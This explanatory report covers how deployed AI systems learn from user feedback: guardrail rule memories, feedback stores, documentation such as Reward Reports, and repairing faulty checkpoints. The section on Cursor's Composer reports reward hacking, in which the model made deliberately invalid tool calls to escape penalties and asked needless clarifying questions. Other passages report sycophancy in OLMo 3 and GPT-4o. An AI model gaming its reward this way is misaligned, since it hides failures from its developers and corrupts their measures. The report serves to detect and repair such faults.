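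The software also groups similar cases from the whole bank of reports. If a group contains both actions the guardrail should allow and actions it should refuse, LiSA writes a narrow rule for each kind and lists what distinguishes them. In one group, the action was telling someone that a man called Ben had attended a lecture. The acceptable cases mostly involved public lectures and interfaith dialogue, while the unacceptable ones involved fringe groups with radical beliefs.

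A single broad rule can't get every case in such a group right. Suppose a group makes up 10% of all cases, and the guardrail should refuse 30% of the group. A rule that allows the whole group then gets 3% of all cases wrong. If η is the share of the group that the guardrail should refuse, the most that narrower rules can recover is

P(group) × min(η, 1 − η).

This is zero if every case in the group has the same right answer, so LiSA writes narrow rules only for mixed groups.

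When the guardrail next checks an action, the system retrieves at most two broad and two narrow rules. The prompt includes an instruction to judge whether each rule applies before deciding. If no rule is available, the fixed guardrail decides alone, so an operator could restore the original guardrail by emptying the memory.

### Why appended rules depend on the order of reports

Adding new rules to the end of the list each day would be simpler, but the result would depend on which reports arrived first.

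Suppose a guardrail controls what an office assistant may disclose about staff. On Monday a user reports that the assistant wrongly refused to give out a colleague's office hours. On Tuesday another user reports that it wrongly revealed a colleague's hospital appointment. A system that appends rules might write "Colleagues' schedules may be shared" on Monday and add "except medical appointments" on Tuesday. If the reports had arrived in the opposite order, it might have written "Colleagues' schedules are private" and then added "except office hours". Although both sets of rules come from the same two reports, only the first lets the assistant say when a colleague is on holiday.

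Appending also fills the memory with overlapping rules, each based on only part of the evidence. LiSA instead rebuilds the set of rules from everything it has collected. If the two reports about schedules fall into the same group, the software detects the conflict and writes a narrow rule for each, regardless of which came first.

The outcome still depends partly on the order in which reports arrive. The larger model writes broad rules only from the latest day's reports, so it generalises from reports that happened to arrive on the same day. The rules in use also affect which mistakes the guardrail makes next, and therefore which reports enter the bank.

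### How much evidence a broad rule needs

A broad rule based on one mistaken report could affect many later decisions. LiSA therefore withholds each broad rule from the guardrail until enough reports support it.

Let θ be the chance that a rule gives the right decision in a new case. Before there are any reports, LiSA treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s supporting and c contradicting reports, the likelihood of each value is proportional to

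θ^s (1 − θ)^c,

which is the Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. LiSA's confidence in the rule is a low quantile of this distribution. At the 5% quantile, which the researchers used, it is the value that θ has a 95% chance of exceeding.

If no reports contradict the rule, the chance that θ is below some value x is x^(s+1). Setting that chance to 0.05 gives

confidence = 0.05^(1/(s+1)).

A rule with one supporting report gets √0.05, or about 0.22, and a rule with ten gets 0.05^(1/11), or about 0.76. Both have a perfect record, but a rule that is right only half the time has a 50% chance of being right once and less than a one in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row.

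In the experiments, the guardrail could use a broad rule only if its confidence was at least 0.55.

| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Confidence | Available to the guardrail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0.53 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0.76 | Yes |

Narrow rules don't have to pass this test. They come from groups of conflicting reports, so the test would tend to remove them in the cases where the guardrail needs a warning. The guardrail receives them with the number of reports on each side.

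The calculation treats the reports as independent evidence, so the threshold protects against occasional mistakes but not shared ones. If fifty customers misremember the same holiday offer, a false refund rule gets a confidence of 0.94, which easily passes the threshold.

The counts can also exaggerate the evidence for a new rule. In the experiments, every report from a day counted for or against every broad rule written that day, depending only on whether the right decision was to allow or to refuse. If the guardrail wrongly refused seven actions in a day and wrongly allowed one, each new broad rule for allowing something would start with seven supporting reports and one contradicting report. It would pass immediately, even if only one of the eight reports concerned its subject.

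### LiSA's results

The researchers used three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ test judgments about whether sharing a piece of information is appropriate, and AgentHarm covers harmful actions by AI agents. The privacy benchmarks provided 50 cases a day for ten simulated days, and AgentHarm provided 60 a day for five.

The researchers compared LiSA with versions of the same guardrail that had no memory or one of three other kinds of memory. AGrail keeps a safety checklist, Synapse retrieves similar past cases, and ReasoningBank writes broad rules. They had to adapt Synapse and ReasoningBank because the original versions handled longer tasks. They also randomly reversed some of the reported labels to simulate unreliable users.

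The scores below are macro-F1 on the final day, averaged over the three benchmarks, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on the cases the guardrail should allow and those it should refuse, and a perfect score is 1.

| Reported labels | No memory | AGrail | Synapse | ReasoningBank | LiSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
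| 10% reversed | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.933 |
| 20% reversed | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.917 |

With correct labels, broad rules helped more than retrieving similar cases, because one rule can cover many situations. With 20% of the labels reversed, broad rules did slightly worse than retrieval, because a rule based on a false report can cause errors in many situations, while a mislabelled case causes them only in cases that resemble it. LiSA also outperformed the methods it was compared with when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the guardrail.

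The researchers then removed parts of LiSA to see what each contributed. With correct labels, removing the narrow rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the confidence test lowered it only to 0.959, though results varied more between runs. The test mattered much more when 20% of the labels were wrong, and the score without it was 0.854. Judging each rule by its share of supporting reports, regardless of how many there were, gave 0.883, compared with 0.917 for the Beta calculation.

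The results also depend on the quality of the model that writes the rules. When the researchers replaced that model with the small one that served as the guardrail, the score with correct labels fell from 0.962 to 0.915. A badly written rule can go on affecting decisions until a later update removes it or reports against it build up.

All of these results come from simulated deployment, in which every mistake the guardrail made was reported. Real users would miss many mistakes and report some only much later. The wrong labels were also random and independent, which suits the confidence calculation. The researchers acknowledge that real labeling errors may be systematic, as with the holiday offer, but did not test that case.

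### Errors that accumulate in a live memory

LiSA updates its rules once a day from reports about mistakes. Many agents instead add to their memory after every task, using their own work as evidence. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied such agents when they retrieve their past work as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent copied the old answer, including its errors. If the agent then stored the new answer, the error could spread to later tasks.

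One agent in the study planned routes for a self-driving car. With a fixed memory of 180 correct examples, 40.5% of its plans were close enough to the right route to count as successes. The success rate fell to 32.5% when the agent stored everything it did, but rose to 50.9% when it stored only plans that passed a comparison with the correct answer, which stood in for a careful human reviewer. When another language model reviewed the plans instead, the rate was only 37.0%, lower than with the fixed memory.

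Deleting bad entries also depended on a reliable reviewer. For an agent that detected network attacks, removing entries that had led to poor results raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the reviewer knew the right answers. With a language model as the reviewer, the same method lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because it could delete useful examples.

Errors can accumulate even when all the evidence is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without a memory. The model received the correct solutions and rewrote its stored lessons after each puzzle. After ten passes through the set, it solved only about 53% of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

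A further experiment used unseen puzzles from the same families and varied which changes the model could make to its memory at each update.

| How GPT-5.4 updated its memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Added lessons after seeing the old ones | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted lessons but never rewrote them | 64.0 |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
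| Kept the solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6 |

Rewriting the lessons did damage because each new version started from the last one, so lost details could not be recovered. Old lessons also influenced new ones, even when the model didn't change the old text. The model lost some information when it first summarised a solution, so no way of writing lessons worked as well as keeping the solutions themselves.

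*LiSA* argues against simply appending rules, while in this experiment appending worked better than rewriting. The two findings are compatible because LiSA merges rules by going back to the reports and original rules it has kept and reusing existing wording, rather than asking a model to revise its previous rules.

More capable models had the same problem. When GPT-5.5 had full control over its memory, its accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than without a memory. Zhang and colleagues accept that keeping every solution can't be a permanent answer either, because the collection grows without limit.

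The error in a faulty rule can also persist after the rule is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent follows the rule, records what it did, and later draws a new rule from that record. The new rule can contain the same error even if the agent never sees the old one again. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

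One proposal is to keep the records and outcomes but discard the rules. For each new task, the agent either uses similar records directly or writes guidance from them and discards it afterwards. Across nine combinations of models and tasks, agents that worked this way succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for agents that only retrieved records and 49.0% for agents that stored rules. In four direct comparisons, discarding the guidance instead of storing it raised success by 3 to 28 percentage points.

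Discarding rules leaves the people who supervise the system without a lasting list to read and approve. It also doesn't completely stop errors from returning, since bad guidance can still affect what the agent does and therefore what it records. To remove an error fully, a developer has to find the records and later rules it influenced, which is possible only if the system logged which rules were in the prompt each time it acted.

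## What should a feedback store record, and why keep feedback that was not used?

If the shop deletes its false refund rule but the error persists, an engineer also has to find the customer's message that started it. That message should be in the feedback store, a lasting record of all the feedback a developer receives, including feedback that changed nothing. The store records each piece of feedback with its context and what the developer did with it.

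### Originals and interpretations

The customer's message about headphones is the original feedback. The rule, any reward computed from the message, and any weights trained on that reward are interpretations of it. Because interpretations can be wrong, the store keeps the original unchanged so that the developer can rebuild everything else from it. If a program has been scoring "not bad at all" as a complaint, the developer can correct the program and rerun it on the old messages. If the developer had kept only the scores, they could not tell which −1s were mistakes.

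A feedback store can record corrections without changing the original. If the customer writes back to withdraw the complaint, the store adds a second record that refers to the first. An investigator can then see both what the customer thinks now and what information the system had at the time.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) used a language model to judge the mood of messages that Google programmers sent to an internal coding assistant. They treated an annoyed message as a sign that the previous answer was bad, but the model often mistook pasted error messages for annoyance. Because the researchers still had the messages, they could separate the programmers' own words from the error text and score those words again.

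Gwern's *Nenex*, a 2023 proposal for a personal wiki with a built-in language model, would keep a log of everything the user does as its master record, including typing, deleting, running a spellcheck and rejecting a suggestion. The wiki's pages would be the result of those actions, and the model would train continually on the log to predict the user's next action. When a better model appeared, the user would train it on the whole log. Gwern estimated that training GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current model, on 12 years of writing for gwern.net would cost about $155.

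A log of actions doesn't explain them, however. Gwern notes that Microsoft Word and Google Docs may record every keystroke but don't ask users to describe their changes, which makes the history less useful for understanding those changes later. Nenex is a design without test results. A company's feedback would also be harder to replay than one person's log. To rebuild a model's weights, the company would also need the starting checkpoint, training code and settings, and random variation could still make the new weights slightly different.

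That effort can help when something goes wrong. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which learns which option to show each visitor, such as a news story on the MSN website. Early in the MSN project, the team found the true cause of a faulty model only after it could fully reproduce what the live system had done.

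### One record, field by field

The table shows a possible record for the customer who misremembered the holiday offer, if an employee checked the correction and rejected it.

| Field | Example | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | The customer's question and the assistant's answer, with the messages around them | What was the customer reacting to? |
| System version | Checkpoint 41, system prompt 12, and the memory rules in the prompt | Which version gave this answer, and would the current one repeat it? |
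| Feedback | The customer's exact words, and the form or chat window they came through | What did the customer say, and what else could they have said? |
| Time | Answer at 10:02 on Monday, reply at 10:03 | Was the policy different then? |
| Protected user identifier | A code in place of the customer's name | Did fifty complaints come from fifty people or from one? |
| Alternatives and probabilities | Refuse the refund, 80%; offer to check, 20% | What else might the system have done? |
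| Interpretation | "Factual correction: refund within 30 days", by version 3 of the sorting program | Did the customer make the mistake, or did the program? |
| Use | Not used | Which rules, rewards or checkpoints did this feedback affect? |
| Reason if not used | Contradicts the current refund policy, according to the employee who checked | Was the rejection right, and is it still right? |

If the shop had used the correction, the "use" field would identify the resulting rule or the checkpoint trained on the correction. That field and the interpretation together record the change's provenance, linking it to the feedback and processing behind it. A message that contains both a correction and a request for shorter answers needs two interpretations, each with its own outcome.

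The system has to save some fields when it answers. For each decision, the Decision Service records the context, the action, the probability of choosing that action, and the reward. The context might include a visitor's browsing history, which other programs keep updating. If the logger looks up the history only when a click arrives, it may save information that the system didn't have when it chose the action.

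A feedback store should also record both the algorithm's choice and what the visitor saw, because the two can differ. MSN's editors sometimes pin a story in place, overriding the algorithm, and Agarwal and colleagues note that typical systems record only what the editors chose. A model trained on such a log would learn from the editors' choices as if the algorithm had made them.

A system that learns from each click as it arrives can temporarily favour sensational headlines, because people click on them more quickly than on other stories. To avoid this, the Decision Service waits the same length of time after every decision before passing the completed record to the learning program.

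A practical feedback store for a language model would save the probability the model assigned to the answer it gave, along with any other drafts it produced. It could not list every possible answer, as a news site can list every story it might have shown, because there are far too many. Developers can later use the saved probabilities to estimate how a different version of the model would have performed.

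The reason for rejecting feedback is worth recording even when the decision seems finished, because the policy behind it may change. If the shop starts refunding opened headphones next month, it could search for corrections it rejected under the old policy and see how customers expect the new one to work. Feedback that stays wrong can also be useful. If fifty customers misremember the same offer, their messages are good evidence that the shop advertised it badly.

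### How Composer exploited what training left out

Cursor's coding model Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Some of these calls are invalid, for example because they have the wrong format. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of training. In the company's post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples.

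Suppose success earns a reward of +1 and failure −1. If Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, trying earns −0.6 on average. A broken call effectively earns 0 because it produces no training example. The broken call can become more likely without being rewarded, because every failed attempt makes trying less probable and some of the lost probability can go to the broken call, the only response that training never penalizes.

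The exclusion can also make the model look better. For example, it might complete 90% of 70 easy tasks and 30% of 30 hard ones.

| | Tasks completed | Tasks counted | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attempts everything | 72 | 100 | 72% |
| Model makes broken calls on 20 hard tasks | 66 | 80 | 82.5% |

The model completes six fewer tasks, but its success rate rises by more than ten points because the 20 broken calls don't count. An engineer who sees only the training examples would think the model had improved.

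Jackson and colleagues describe leaving these examples out of training, which does not require deleting them. A developer who keeps the excluded examples and the reason for each exclusion can count them by checkpoint and task type. In the invented figures, the broken calls affect 20 of the 30 hard tasks and none of the easy ones, which would be very unlikely if the faults were random.

Composer's other way of gaming its reward did not depend on exclusion. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but declining to write code could not. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants it to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions never became a bad choice. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through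 monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised Composer's behaviour.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, but also more likely to be caught, because real users want their work done. They therefore treat each attempt as a bug report about the training system. That seems too optimistic for the clarifying questions, since any one of them could look sensible and a user would probably answer it instead of complaining. The pattern shows up only in the proportion of all responses that contain edits, so the developer needs to store more than complaints, including records, or at least counts, of responses that drew no feedback.

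### FeedbackLogs

Individual records can show how a message became a training example, but not why the developers chose a particular reward or rejected another solution. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to document those decisions.

A FeedbackLog begins with the state of the project, including its data, models and measures of success. Each record then covers one consultation, including whom the team asked and why, what the team showed them, and how they responded. It also lists every change the team considered, where and when in the development process each would apply, why the team chose it and what effect it had. A final summary describes the finished system in the same terms as the starting point.

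Barker and colleagues consider the team's justification even more important when the team decides to do nothing. They also suggest trying changes one at a time where possible, to separate their effects. In a demonstration log for an image-recognition model, a regulator requires at least 50% accuracy on a set of difficult vehicle pictures, and the model scores 34%. No single change is enough, but two together raise the score to 55%. Because the log includes the separate trials, a later engineer can see why the team needed both changes.

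The evidence of practical use is slight. The researchers interviewed three practitioners and collected three logs from industry projects, all unfinished. One came from a national healthcare body that was building a WhatsApp assistant for people with asthma. Clinicians listed the questions that patients and doctors usually ask, and the team considered either training the model on the list or making it a requirement that the system answer those questions. Training gave unstable results, so the team chose the requirement. The log preserves the failed option, which a description of the finished assistant would probably omit.

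One practitioner said that technical staff sometimes lost track of which versions an A/B test was comparing and why, because teams used different software. A shared log could help, but two of the three practitioners expected chasing colleagues for entries to be a nuisance. Barker (2023), summarizing *FeedbackLogs*, adds that practitioners worried about privacy when feedback is sensitive.

Nobody could fill in such a form for every thumbs-down, but a developer could write one entry for each decision, such as excluding invalid tool calls, and link it to the thousands of records it affected.

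### Reward Reports

A Reward Report records what a system is designed to maximise and how that changes, whereas a FeedbackLog records consultations. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of Reward Reports in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. They intended the reports for regulators, standards bodies and civil society organisations as well as developers, and wanted outsiders to be able to audit design choices and contest them in court.

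Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, provide a template with six sections:

- **System details** identify who is responsible for the system and when the reward was in use.
- **Optimisation intent** explains the goal, the measures included in the reward, other measures the developer watches, and known cases of reward hacking.
- **Institutional interface** covers the people and organisations the system affects, and how they can challenge its decisions.
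- **Implementation** describes how the developer computes the reward and handles the data, including whether it is "reweighted, filtered, or discarded".
- **Evaluation** gives test results and discusses how well they predict behaviour in real use.
- **System maintenance** sets dates for revising the report and events that require an earlier revision, and keeps a log of changes and the reasons for them.

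To answer the question about discarded data, Cursor would have had to record that it excluded invalid tool calls. That record might not have led anyone to predict what Composer would do, but it would have given investigators a place to start. A drop in the share of responses containing edits could also count as an event that requires a revision.

The template borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, but developers can use it for other systems that are retrained on data collected during use. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) takes the same view and says good documentation should connect a system's overall results to specific design decisions.

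Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues wrote example Reward Reports for four systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. They corresponded with BlenderBot 3's designers before writing that report, which raises questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline. The examples show that people can fill in the template for quite different systems. They are weaker evidence that a busy product team would keep a report up to date, which is the main purpose of a Reward Report.

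### What the interface lets people say

Even a store that keeps all feedback can miss most of what users experienced, because users can only send what the interface accepts. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback on those features. Those 32 nearly always asked about bad answers, but much less often about good ones.

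Many products offered a list of preset complaints. These lists always covered answer quality, such as relevance, accuracy or tone, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. In some products, users had to find a separate "Report" option for such problems. A store may therefore contain no complaints of bias because the form didn't list bias as an option.

The researchers also designed a feedback form and tested it with 13 eBay users, each of whom imagined a problem with one of the site's AI features. Some who imagined serious problems ignored the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and looked for another way to report them, especially if they thought the buttons only counted votes. Some weren't sure how "Stereotyping or bias" could apply to eBay's AI features, and most took "Unsafe" to mean physical danger, not harassment. When a feature produced both text and a list of products,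 people disagreed about which part a thumbs-down would refer to.

These misunderstandings are a good reason to store the form's version with the feedback. If eBay changes "Unsafe" to "Inappropriate or harmful" and the number of reports doubles, the assistant may not have gotten worse. Frik and colleagues recommend removing or rewording preset complaints that people rarely use, but keeping the categories for harm and bias because even rare reports of those matter.

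Most of the products didn't tell users what would happen to their feedback, who would see it or what other data would go with it. Some participants doubted that anyone would read it. They were more confident after using the new form, partly because it seemed designed for AI features. But the study had only 13 participants, all customers of one site, so it can't show how common any of these reactions are. eBay funded the study and employs two of its authors, although the outside researchers ran and analysed the user tests.

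### Who gives feedback

Users rate very few answers. Nam and colleagues studied 372 Google programmers who exchanged about 36,000 messages with a coding assistant over nine weeks. The programmers used the thumbs buttons on about 200 of those messages, or 0.6%. The mood of the programmers' own messages gave feedback on about 8%, and seven-eighths of that feedback was negative.

The automatic mood labels matched those of human readers in 75% of the cases checked, but even a correct label doesn't explain why someone is annoyed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) studied similar signals in public chat logs and found them noisy as training data. Besides poor answers, it considered unclear requests from users and refusals by the model as causes.

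People who give feedback also differ from those who don't. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. Among the 152 who had written comments, concern about social or ethical problems was the least common of the listed motives. More than a third of those who had never given feedback through ChatGPT's interface didn't know they could.

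The survey reached mostly young people and more men than women, and Cooper and Zafiroglu say it doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general. They also point out that only people who use ChatGPT can give feedback through it. For example, someone who receives a misleading report that a colleague wrote with ChatGPT can't use a thumbs-down button to report the problem.

The most direct distortion is that unhappy users are more likely to rate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were good, when the estimated true share was 83%. Both figures come from an earlier document by Morandi and Viswanathan, but a gap of that size is easy to produce. Suppose 8,300 of 10,000 answers are good and 1,700 are bad. If users rate 1% of the good answers and 9.5% of the bad ones, the store receives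 83 thumbs-up and about 162 thumbs-down, so 34% of the ratings are positive.

Those ratings alone aren't enough to determine the true share. If everyone had been equally likely to rate, the same 245 ratings would mean that 34% of the answers were good. Morandi and Viswanathan try to solve this by grouping conversations by topic and adding rough assumptions about how often happy and unhappy users respond. They tested the method on a public dataset with simulated ratings, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The raw average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points, and the best version of their method by 4 to 13. Similar methods without those assumptions were wrong by 22 to 33 points.

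A developer can avoid most of this guesswork by having people judge a random sample of all conversations, including unrated ones. If reviewers check 400 conversations and find 332 good, the estimated share of good conversations is 83%, plus or minus about four percentage points. This works only if the store keeps some unrated conversations and the reviewers can recognise a bad answer.

### Protecting the record

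A store is useful as evidence only if people can trust that nobody has quietly changed it. Barker and colleagues suggest letting as many staff as possible read a FeedbackLog but very few edit it, and they leave the exact permissions to each team. Such wide read access suits a log of decisions better than one of customers' messages, which may contain addresses or medical details. The shop could let all its engineers see that it had rejected a refund correction and why, but let only a few investigators read the conversation.

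The AI system should not have permission to change or delete records. Composer learned to keep its failures out of training, and a model with write access to the store could do the same by deleting complaints.

Permissions don't stop an administrator who has full access, but a tamper-evident log can reveal what the administrator did. It uses a hash, a short code that a program computes from a piece of text. Changing even one letter gives a different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. The program computes the code for record 501 from that record's contents and the code for record 500. If someone later alters record 300, its code and the codes of all later records no longer match.

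An administrator could still alter record 300 and recompute every later code. To make such a change detectable, the developer can send the latest code to an outside auditor each day. The auditor doesn't need to see the records unless there is a dispute, in which case the auditor recomputes the codes from the store and compares them with the daily copies.

This method detects changes to records, but it can't show that the records were true or complete to begin with. If a program drops complaints before they reach the store, the codes will still match. The developer can look for such losses by comparing the app's count of button presses with the number of ratings that reached the store.

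Permanent records also conflict with a customer's request to delete a conversation. One solution is to keep the conversation in a separate database and put only its hash in the tamper-evident log. The hash is computed with a secret random value so that nobody can use it to guess the text. The shop can then delete the conversation and the random value without breaking the log's hash chain, though it can no longer use that conversation to rebuild anything.

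## How can stored feedback be used to repair a misbehaving system?

Suppose the shop trained its assistant on the corrections from the fifty customers who misremembered the holiday offer, and checkpoint 42 now promises refunds for opened headphones. Finding the cause may take weeks, so the shop first has to limit the harm to customers and restore an earlier version. It can then find out when the behaviour began, trace and correct its cause, rebuild the assistant from the stored feedback, and test it before release.

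### Limiting the harm and rolling back

The fastest measures don't change the model's weights. The shop can add an instruction to the system prompt or send all refund questions to staff. OpenAI made a similar change to GPT-4o's system prompt before it restored the previous version of the model.

Restoring checkpoint 41 may not be enough, because the system prompt and the stored rules may also have changed since then. The feedback store lists which versions ran together, so the shop can restore a combination known to have worked. The shop then goes without any improvements in checkpoint 42 until the repair is finished.

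The shop also has to pause training on new feedback, or the next nightly batch may introduce the same fault into checkpoint 41. It should still collect feedback and keep a copy of the faulty checkpoint 42, which engineers will need to reproduce the problem.

### Finding when the behaviour began

Engineers then write a test for the behaviour, such as several hundred questions about opened headphones, and run it on older checkpoints. If the fault appeared in one release and stayed, they can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Releasing every five hours produces 144 checkpoints in a month, and this search finds the first faulty one in about eight tests. Rare faults need longer tests, and engineers would need roughly 2,300 questions per checkpoint to reliably tell a 1% fault rate from a 2% rate.

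Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to one stage of its training. They asked each checkpoint 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong, using 11 different wordings. After training to imitate example answers, the model gave in 12% of the time. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, it gave in 32% of the time. The last stage left the rate about the same, so the cause had to be in the preference optimisation stage.

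Developers can also use records of ordinary use to find out when a model's behavior changed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the history of a case mentioned by Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which the company's models began putting goblins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, but the company did not find the cause until the habit grew more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

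### Tracing the behaviour to a cause

OpenAI narrowed the search by looking at which users saw mentions of goblins. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

For the same training tasks, OpenAI then compared the model's answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had created this signal itself, so users' ratings didn't cause the problem, but a developer could check a signal based on ratings in the same way.

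Goblins had also become more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. This may be partly because OpenAI reused answers from one round of training as examples for another. Engineers found many goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Removing the reward signal would have left those examples in place, so the company filtered the training data as well. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the goblins in its coding tool, Codex.

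Here the cause was a rule for computing rewards. In other cases an engineer wants to know which individual records caused a behaviour. A keyword search is a good start, and would probably find all fifty messages about headphones, but it doesn't help if the records never mention the behaviour, as with OLMo 3. Its preference data contained about 260,000 pairs of answers, but only 11 included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Blank and colleagues used a tracing method to find the examples most associated with sycophancy and removed up to 60,000 of them, with little effect.

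The sycophancy depended on which models had written the answers. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on those pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. The signal was weak in each pair and spread across the whole dataset, so an engineer inspecting one pair at a time would have found nothing wrong.

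### How well can engineers trace individual examples?

Many tracing methods are based on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if the developer retrained it without a particular example. Measuring this directly would take one retraining per example. The estimate needs none:

influence = g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example).

Each g is a gradient, which describes how small changes in the weights would affect the model's error on that text. H describes how sharply the error curves around the current weights. The influence is high if training on the example moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely. For large models H is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

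Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether these estimates find the right examples. They trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data without any sentence that had a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good tracing method should rank them highly. The highly ranked examples were relevant on average, but they often didn't contain the pattern or support the fact. The models were GPT-2-style and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards.

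Results on larger models are no more encouraging. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a test on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another test, ordinary keyword search was better at finding such documents. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which proposes a method based on a model's internal representations, also notes that existing methods scale poorly to the number of parameters in modern models.

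The highest-ranked example can be particularly misleading. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looked at what leads a model to express confidence in its answers. For one model, the single most influential examples pointed to a different kind of training text than the average of the top ten did.

It is therefore safer to treat a high influence score as a lead. An engineer can test it by leaving the suspected records out of a short training run and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. Provenance helps more than any of these methods because it narrows the search to the feedback that went into checkpoint 42.

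### Three faults that need different repairs

Once engineers have found the relevant feedback, they still need to know what was wrong with it.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bad feedback | Fifty customers claim a refund that no longer exists | Exclude their corrections and undo what the model learned from them |
| Good feedback, wrongly interpreted | A program scores "not bad at all" as a complaint | Correct the program and rerun it on the original messages |
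| A sound signal with too much weight | Honest ratings outweigh the signal for correct answers | Keep the ratings, reduce their weight and retrain |

Reading a sample of the original messages is often enough to identify the cause. If customers were mistaken or lying, the feedback was bad. If they were right but the recorded interpretation doesn't match what they wrote, the program is at fault. If the messages and the interpretations both look reasonable, the weighting is the next thing to check.

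The distinction matters because the wrong repair can discard useful feedback. Deleting every "not bad at all" would remove praise. After the GPT-4o episode, deleting all thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would have removed a signal that OpenAI described as often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In the earlier invented example of flattery, the developer halved the main signal and gave user ratings a weight of 0.4, after which a candid answer scored 0.60 and a flattering one 0.62. If the developer lowers that weight to 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.55 and the flattering one 0.54. The candid answer scores higher at any weight below a third, and the developer can keep every rating. But a lead of 0.01 is too narrow to rely on, so restoring the main signal would be the better repair.

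### Correcting the rule and replaying the store

After the shop reruns its corrected sorting program on the stored messages, it can train a new version of its model from the last checkpoint that the old program hadn't affected.

Before training, an engineer can list the messages whose scores have changed. If the correction was meant to affect phrases like "not bad at all" but a tenth of all messages have new scores, the new program probably has a fault of its own. This check takes very little compute compared with a training run.

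The shop can also replay the feedback twice, once with the old program and once with the corrected one. If the old program doesn't reproduce the fault, the engineers have probably misdiagnosed it, or the store lacks something that affected the original run. If both versions have the fault, the correction missed the cause. Replaying the old program as well doubles the amount of training, but without it the engineers could mistake a fault that disappeared by chance for one they had repaired.

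### Removing records by retraining

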